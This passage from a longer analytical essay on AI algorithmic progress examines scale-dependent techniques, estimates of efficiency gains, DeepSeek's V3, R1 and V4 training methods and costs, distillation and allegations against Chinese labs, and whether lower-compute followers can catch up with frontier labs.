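| Technique | Expected to need large compute? | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier tokens) | Yes | 0.52 | 0.96 |
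| Multi-query attention (shares part of the attention calculation to save memory) | Yes | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | No | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embedding | No | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two combined with FlashAttention | No | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A researcher who tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have concluded that it doubled the compute needed for training, and might have dropped it. Neither attention technique beat the unmodified model even at 110 million parameters, so the experiment shows only that the harm shrinks with size. The techniques expected to help equally at any size also lost much of their advantage in the larger model, so the techniques don't divide neatly into the two categories. Some of the differences may be noise, because the experiment used only two sizes and stopped the runs after about a twelfth of full training.

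The opposite mistake is also common. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments alone cannot rule out either mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much compute is needed to validate a technique. Josephson (2025), a member of Sanderson's team, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that large amounts of compute give a lab an advantage in research as well as in training. He reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who has written widely on how fast AI could progress, that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few labs can afford frontier runs. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use hundreds of H100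 chips, far more than an independent researcher has. On this view, testing an idea takes less compute than a lab's largest run but much more than a university can usually afford.

The transformer went through all three stages. Small experiments in the original paper were enough to validate it for translation, where the standard version matched the best earlier system with about a twentieth of the compute. By Gundlach's extrapolation, the gain over LSTMs was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and about 1,300-fold by 2023, including the gain from dividing compute better between model and data. The developers with the largest training runs got most of that gain, and few of them had paid for the original experiments.

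Finding the correction to Kaplan's advice was also expensive, because it required many large runs. The LessWrong post suggests that the two-year delay was partly due to this expense and partly because the mistake cost little until runs became very large. FlashAttention, by contrast, took few resources to find, check and use.

Compute can also make a technique easier to find. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM on a large run, because the transformer's advantage is so big at that scale. On a small run, a researcher has to build and tune the transformer well to see any benefit. A lab with less compute can make up for this with skill, but it can't do much about a technique that only works at a scale it can't reach.

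### Doubts about the estimates

Ho and colleagues had to rely on models that other people had chosen to train. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that a lab decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are, while the fitted formula assumes that all labs' algorithms are equally good in a given year. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the formula attributes gains from algorithms to data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If better algorithms let a lab beat its rivals with a smaller run, the estimate is too high. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

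Whitfill also notes that controlled experiments have found an exponent for data of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. With the lower exponent, extra data seems to reduce loss very little, so even a small improvement in loss looks like an enormous saving of data. His first guess is that they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Applying that correction to the whole estimate would cut the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, which is less than the 7.9-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues measured directly on small models. The correction is therefore probably too large, and Whitfill says the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

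Comparing individual models is no more reliable. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200-million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made many such comparisons and got a very wide range of results. It had too few models at different sizes to test whether gains depend on scale.

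Gundlach and colleagues avoided selection bias by choosing the compute for each run themselves, but their runs were small. The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and the largest model had 29 million parameters. Extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating over four or five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Over that range, a small error in the exponents causes a large error in the estimated gain. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, starting from the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Most of the gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes.

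The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little about scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues may have erred in the opposite direction by treating mixture of experts as a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP, and both find that the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, an even larger share of progress depended on scale.

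Some important gains come from the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, researchers combined a typical model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a typical training dataset from each year, and scored the results on a set of fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest raised the score by 12.0, and switching from the oldest design to the newest raised it by 3.7. The researchers think better designs mattered mainly because they made much larger runs possible, by preventing failures such as unstable training, and a small experiment cannot capture this.

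They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both poor and good text. Forethought cites another study in which filtering helped when compute was low but hurt when there was enough of it. If that is right, better filtering helps the smaller lab more, as in the last row of the table of two labs. Open datasets also make it easy to adopt.

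A measure based on FLOP also leaves out engineering that saves time instead of arithmetic. In Sanderson's larger model, FlashAttention produced no gain in FLOP but cut training from 484 minutes to 320. However, counting such work can overstate the gain. The LessWrong post gives the example of a lab whose chips run at 60% of full speed. The lab buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, so the speed drops to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The lab could call this a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting the same improvement twice. The post suggests that this may inflate some of the labs' own figures, such as the guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 4-fold gain per year.

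Reasoning models are the largest omission. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first ones improved scores on some tests by as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though they cost more to run. Its author's own guess is that all software progress, including post-training, amounts to a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. The labs publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend.

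Forethought expects reinforcement learning to be scale-dependent, because a small model that almost never solves a problem produces few successful attempts to reinforce. But nobody has published a function f(C) for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether this gain favours the largest labs as much as the transformer did.

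## DeepSeek as a test of low-cost training

DeepSeek, a lab in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, is the best-known example of a company nearly catching up with OpenAI despite having far fewer chips. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model, and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025 and did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Investors sold technology stocks, according to CTV News. How far the case shows that training can be cheap depends on what DeepSeek did, what its figures leave out and how much of the saving was predictable.

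### How V2 and V3 saved compute

DeepSeek kept the transformer and made it cheaper. Its biggest saving came from mixture of experts, a design that uses only a few of many sub-networks, or experts, for each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" transformer uses all its parameters. In most of V3's layers, a router scores how well each expert suits a token and picks the best eight, and one further expert processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Its predecessor V2, from earlier in 2024, had 236 billion and used 21 billion.

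In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen and 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both dense models. V3 beat these and other open-weight models on most of DeepSeek's tests, while using 37% less arithmetic per token than Qwen and 90% less than Llama. Better data and training methods also helped, so the mixture-of-experts design explains only part of the result.

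Using experts saves little if the router keeps picking the same few, because the chips holding the others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty in the loss, which could make the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

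Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2, saves memory. For each token it has read, a transformer stores a key, which determines how much attention later tokens pay to it, and a value, the information they take from it. These stored numbers, known as the key-value cache, fill a chip's memory when a text is long. DeepSeek's method stores one shorter list of numbers, c, and works out the rest from it:

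c = W₁·h, key = W₂·c, value = W₃·c

Here h is the network's current description of the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of parameters. (A small extra key records the token's position.) V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token and Llama 3.1 405B stores 516, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in Llama. This is partly because V3 has about half as many layers, but it also stores about 3.6 times less per layer. The smaller store makes inference much cheaper but hardly changes the cost of pre-training.

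DeepSeek also trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, when 16 bits were usual. In theory this doubles the speed of the main calculations and halves the memory they need. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number forces a coarse scale on its whole group, and the small numbers round to zero. DeepSeek gave small groups of numbers, such as 128 at a time, their own scales. Its chips also added up 8-bit products too roughly, with errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the software regularly moved partial sums to a more precise part of the chip. DeepSeek kept the higher precision for attention and other sensitive steps.

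In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training. Closing a 0.25% gap would take about 5% more compute, given the exponent of 0.054 from the 2020 scaling-law study. That is small compared with the gain from nearly doubling the speed of most of the arithmetic.

DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for China to comply with American export controls. It calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Mixture of experts makes slow links a bigger problem because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the calculation, so a chip that did one after the other would spend only about half its time calculating. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, sends data for one batch of text while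 the chip processes another. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four of its eight-chip machines. The token crosses the slow network once per machine, then travels over the faster links inside the machine.

A comparison with Llama gives a rough idea of what each technique was worth. Sanderson and colleagues note that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours on Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek used on a model that did as well or better. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama needed about ten times as much arithmetic per token, which explains nearly the whole gap. Each chip did about as much arithmetic per hour in both runs. On these figures, the 8-bit numbers and the communication work made up for slower links and the extra traffic between experts, but did not let DeepSeek's chips do more arithmetic per hour than Meta's.

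### R1 and group relative policy optimization

Epoch AI pointed out that public discussion of R1 often confused two stages of training. V3 was the pre-training run, and R1 added reinforcement learning, which costs much less.

Reinforcement learning needs some way to tell whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt will score. The critic is often as large as the model in training. DeepSeek dropped it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

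A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i, the advantage, sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model tries a question 16 times, as R1 did, and gets 4 right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.9. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

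Other terms in the formula limit how far the model can change at each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that dropping the critic cuts the model copies in memory from three to two.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to V3's base model without first doing supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek rewarded this model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning in a required format, but did not grade the reasoning. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

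R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model and began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and added a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the result with other models, using OpenAI's own figures for o1:

| Test | GPT-4o | V3 | o1 | R1 |
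|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9% | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in programming, but it answered far fewer factual questions correctly. V3 had already trailed GPT-4o on such questions, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks did little to close that gap.

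### What the runs cost

DeepSeek calculated the cost of both models at a rental price of $2 per H800 hour:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

V3's three training stages come to 2.788 million GPU hours and $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 stages come to $294,000, which DeepSeek first reported in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper. That figure excludes trials with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips. The promising results of those trials persuaded DeepSeek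 to go ahead with the full-size run. Neither total includes salaries.

The stated chip-hours for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and data and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours. The usual formula for pre-training compute gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which means the H800s ran at about 17% of their peak 8-bit speed, within the range that Denain and Wu assume for such runs. These checks confirm the cost of a run of that size, but they do not test whether V3 was unusually good for its compute. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* did judge it extremely good per FLOP compared with its peers.

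Buying and running the hardware for such research costs far more. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. It thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, shared with High-Flyer, an affiliated hedge fund that uses them for trading.

Headlines that set $1.6 billion against $5.6 million compared the price of a fleet of chips that lasts for years with the rent on 2,048 chips for about two months. Renting 20,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost $350 million, and V3's final run would be 1.6% of that. Some of the remaining compute went to trading and serving users, so this percentage isn't directly comparable with the 9.6% of research compute that OpenAI used for final runs. It still suggests that V3's final run took a small share of DeepSeek's chip time.

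Epoch AI compares DeepSeek with OpenAI by compute instead of money. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including pre-training, and o1 about 4 × 10^25. It calls the o1 figure a speculative guess that assumes OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage added little compute. The second assumption holds for R1, whose reasoning stage took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3. If the guess is right, DeepSeek came close to o1 with about a tenth of the compute, but Epoch AI adds that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

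### Did scarce chips make DeepSeek efficient?

Many people concluded that export controls had forced DeepSeek to be inventive. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek's work on communication between chips fits this explanation best, since a lab with H100s had less need of it. But that work mostly made up for the H800's reduced speed.

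Mixture of experts, the technique that saved the most arithmetic, fits the scarcity explanation less well, because researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, developed it for large language models years earlier. Scarcity may still explain why DeepSeek took the design further than Meta did. Meta had enough computing power to train a dense model, and chose one for Llama 3.1 because it expected training to be more stable. The export controls may therefore have had more effect on which known techniques were worth the effort than on who invented them.

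DeepSeek was also short of chips only by American standards. By SemiAnalysis's count, renting its chips for a year would have cost about as much as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent on research compute in a year. Other Chinese labs faced the same export controls and did not produce a model comparable to V3 in 2024. We can't tell from one success how much was due to scarcity and how much to a good team with a rich parent company.

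### Was V3 on trend?

The compute needed for a given performance falls every year. Dario Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, centres on this trend. He thought V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. A year's progress would make an equally good model three or four times cheaper. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by enough to account for another factor of two in cost, so a cost up to eight times lower would be normal.

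Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is on trend. This holds even at the slower rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. If the compute required halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and the factor of two for V3's lower quality raises the expected difference to 5.7. But if Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was 9 times cheaper and ahead of both trends. Anthropic has not published the exact figure.

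Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, pointed out in a public reply that Amodei relied on unpublished internal tests to show that V3 lagged, and compared DeepSeek's published cost with a vague one for Anthropic. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay partly to defend export controls, while Wolf's company benefits when open models do well.

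Sanderson and colleagues drew a different lesson from V3, arguing that even effective export controls cannot completely stop such progress. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes much further and claims DeepSeek proved that the high cost of earlier models was never technically necessary. That does not follow from a later model, because GPT-4's developers could not use techniques that nobody had yet tested at that scale, and the first lab to reach a level of capability pays for experiments that later labs can skip.

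A model can also be on trend and still be inventive, because the trend is made up of techniques like DeepSeek's. Multi-head latent attention and large-scale 8-bit training were real contributions. Amodei argues only that V3 was not far ahead of the field as a whole.

### What DeepSeek could learn from others

DeepSeek started late enough to learn from its rivals. Like the waiting lab in the bandit example, it saw a rival's trial succeed when OpenAI announced o1. It released R1 four months later.

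However, DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1, and OpenAI released almost no details of how it trained o1. DeepSeek denies training R1 on reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that R1 might have inspired almost all the work in 2025 on reinforcement learning in language models.

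By a rough calculation, the ordinary trend could explain part of the tenfold gap with o1. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 seven months later. Seven months of progress accounts for a factor of 1.8 at Ho's rate and 2.2 at Amodei's. If V3 was also worse by Amodei's factor of two, a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 remains for DeepSeek's ingenuity and everything else. An error of that size in Epoch AI's guess about o1 would remove it.

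### The V4 models of 2026

DeepSeek designed its next generation of models mainly for long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes preview versions of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can process up to a million tokens at once.

They do so by compressing the key-value cache along the length of the text. Some layers merge the entries for every few neighbouring tokens into one, then use only the merged entries that seem most relevant to each new token. Other layers merge much longer stretches and use all the merged entries. Both kinds also use the most recent tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per new token that the earlier V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache. V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and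 7% of the cache.

DeepSeek also adopted the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot AI had already shown to work in a trillion-parameter model. V4's attention keeps its scores in range by design, so DeepSeek did not need the safeguard that Moonshot had added. In post-training, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them.

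V4-Pro was not especially cheap to train. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula works out to about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3. At V3's speed and price, the final run alone would take about 8 million chip-hours and cost about $16 million. V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute than V3, and DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most internal tests.

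The larger savings come when the model is used. *AgBench* (2026) lists V4-Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Input that the model has already processed costs $0.0028 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the normal price. If an AI agent consults the same 100,000-token record 50 times, the input would cost 70 cents without that discount and about 3 cents with it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a September follow-up with a redesigned network, also meant to make long-running agents cheaper.

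In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in reasoning and slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the frontier by three to six months. On public tests of agent tasks, V4-Pro was level with other open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and slightly behind the best closed ones. These comparisons predate the flagship models the American labs released in November.

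V4 was less of a surprise than R1, although its lag was about the same. R1 came about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, but few people had expected a Chinese lab to be so close, and no other open-weight model could do what R1 did. By 2026 several open-weight models could, and V4-Pro had taken three times V3's compute to keep pace. DeepSeek calls V4.1-Flash a starting point for its continued scaling.

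## How far followers with less compute can catch up

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. Matching the frontier a few months late is much easier than overtaking it. Epoch AI describes three ways a lab with a tenth of a leader's compute might compensate: inventing better methods faster than the leader, copying the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's models. The last two can at best bring a lab to a level another lab has already reached, so a follower that wants to lead must eventually invent something. Catching up still helps, because a lab that has caught up needs only one good idea to take the lead.

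All three help a follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader, because a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold when both labs save the same proportion.

### Inventing faster

Labs with less compute have a stronger motive to save it, but labs with more compute have most of the other advantages. They can run more experiments, pay higher salaries, and gain more from techniques whose benefit grows with scale. Epoch AI adds that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It doubts that labs with less compute will innovate much faster than the leaders, and notes that software innovations big enough to offset a tenfold compute gap are rare. It names one possible exception, reasoning models, which came from OpenAI.

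The lab with less compute would also have to keep its invention secret. Moonshot reported that Muon halved the compute it needed, which could have cut a tenfold gap to fivefold, but any larger lab can adopt the published method and restore the gap.

### Copying a method

A small team can reconstruct much of a frontier system from an outline, as happened with DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. In late 2020 AlphaFold 2 far outperformed its rivals at CASP14, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Outsiders knew that it compared related protein sequences, used attention and predicted the structure directly, but did not know the exact network, loss function or training techniques. Within about seven months a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. The RoseTTAFold paper and DeepMind's came out on the same day in July 2021.

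RoseTTAFold was good but clearly worse than AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes matched the real ones, compared with about 90%. Epoch AI, which read these scores off a chart, estimates that the academics behind RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much compute. They needed 64 chips for four weeks, which is little compute by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1 needed nearly 3,000 times as much, so a university team could not come as close to a frontier language model.

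Copying takes time as well. Even a lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not freed them from having to find out what works. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. That benefit doesn't look large enough to replace nine-tenths of a research budget.

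Leading labs also read papers from labs with less compute, and researchers move between the two in both directions. If the leaders kept their work secret while the followers published theirs, copying would favour the leaders.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the original technique, the smaller model learns from the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token. If the stronger model gives "chocolate" 50% and "coffee" 20%, the smaller model learns more from those probabilities than from the word "chocolate" alone. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom reveal full probabilities, so rivals train on the text instead, and people now call both methods distillation. Distillation favours followers because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

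When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples drawn mainly from R1's answers. That came to roughly 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the text used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
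| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The larger Qwen models came fairly close to R1, and even the 7-billion-parameter model did so on the easier mathematics. On GPQA, a harder test with four answer choices per question, the smallest model did not score much above the 25% expected from guessing.

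The Qwen models would have needed several times as much compute to reach the same GPQA scores by pre-training alone, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH scores. Epoch AI distrusts gains that differ so much between tests, so it looked for models that do well on many. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

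Distilled models may also look better on tests than in use. The mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, and a follower can choose training examples to suit particular tests. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, points out that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build the training tasks and pay for the runs.

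### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic bans rivals from training on Claude's outputs and does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese companies of doing it anyway, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
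|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these claims because the post describes the evidence without publishing it.

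None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that, in the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5. *AI experts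 blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers replied that there was no evidence Kimi K3 had been distilled, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

Anthropic then published a longer report in September. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, it attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of using a shell company to resell access to American models. Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to a request outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had said shortly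 before that such accusations had "no factual or legal basis".

If the February figures are right, they matter much more for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. At Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens an exchange, MiniMax could have collected over 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen. DeepSeek's total would be about 1.5 billion, which could help with particular skills but could not account for a model like V3.

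Anthropic argues that the allegations strengthen the case for export controls, because distilling at this scale requires advanced chips. But the imitation itself needs few chips. By the usual formula, training a model of V3's size on 100 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train V3. A follower needs the chips mainly to build a base model good enough to learn from Claude, and for any reinforcement learning afterwards.

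### The measured lag

To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI combines many test scores into one index. It assumes that a model's score on any test rises along an S-shaped curve with the model's underlying ability, then estimates the abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the scores. A follower's lag is the time between a leading model reaching a given ability and the follower reaching it.

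*Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites an October 2025 measurement by Epoch AI that put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Another Epoch AI estimate, from early 2026, put Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two figures are hard to reconcile, and the estimated lag evidently depends on which models and dates one counts. Both estimates predate the current flagship models.

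In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag of open-weight models as roughly constant, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. The open-weight lag also depends on business decisions. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, so open-weight models look further behind than the labs that build them.

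### Why capabilities might converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a follower can catch up almost completely without ever raising its budget. The reason is diminishing returns. They assume this scaling law:

L(C) = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

A follower spends $1,000 on every training run. A leader also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Their reducible errors would develop like this:

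| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's spending on a run | Leader's reducible error | Follower's reducible error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has almost no error left to remove while the follower keeps improving. With the much smaller exponent of the 2020 scaling-law study, the peak would come after about ten years. The last row is impossible, since $110 trillion is about what the whole world produces in a year. The conclusion does not depend on that row, because a leader that stops raising its budget loses its advantage sooner.

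Pachocki argues that a small gap in loss may still be a large gap in ability. Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. For the gap of 0.09 after ten years, the formula gives about 30 tokens. They concede that their argument may fail when models learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, because such models no longer converge on a fixed body of human text.

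The argument is stronger for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues use a conservative estimate that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. A customer with a fixed budget can then run an effectively nine times larger model each year, and training a model that size takes about 81 times the compute. This 81-fold growth outpaces the leader's 14-fold growth, so the customer can soon afford the best model available. Results on one knowledge test support this, as models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of their gap to the best model by 2025. For models with a fixed training budget, the evidence was inconclusive, and the gap appeared constant or growing.

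In practice, most followers raise their budgets. At these growth rates, a lab that always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the same algorithms, reaches each level about ten and a half months after the leader. A lag of three to seven months would imply a compute gap of only about two to five times. If the true gap is tenfold, followers are making up a factor of two to five by other means, which is consistent with Epoch AI's guess about distillation. The lag would also look this short if followers' models did better on tests than in real use.

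### When the measure has no ceiling

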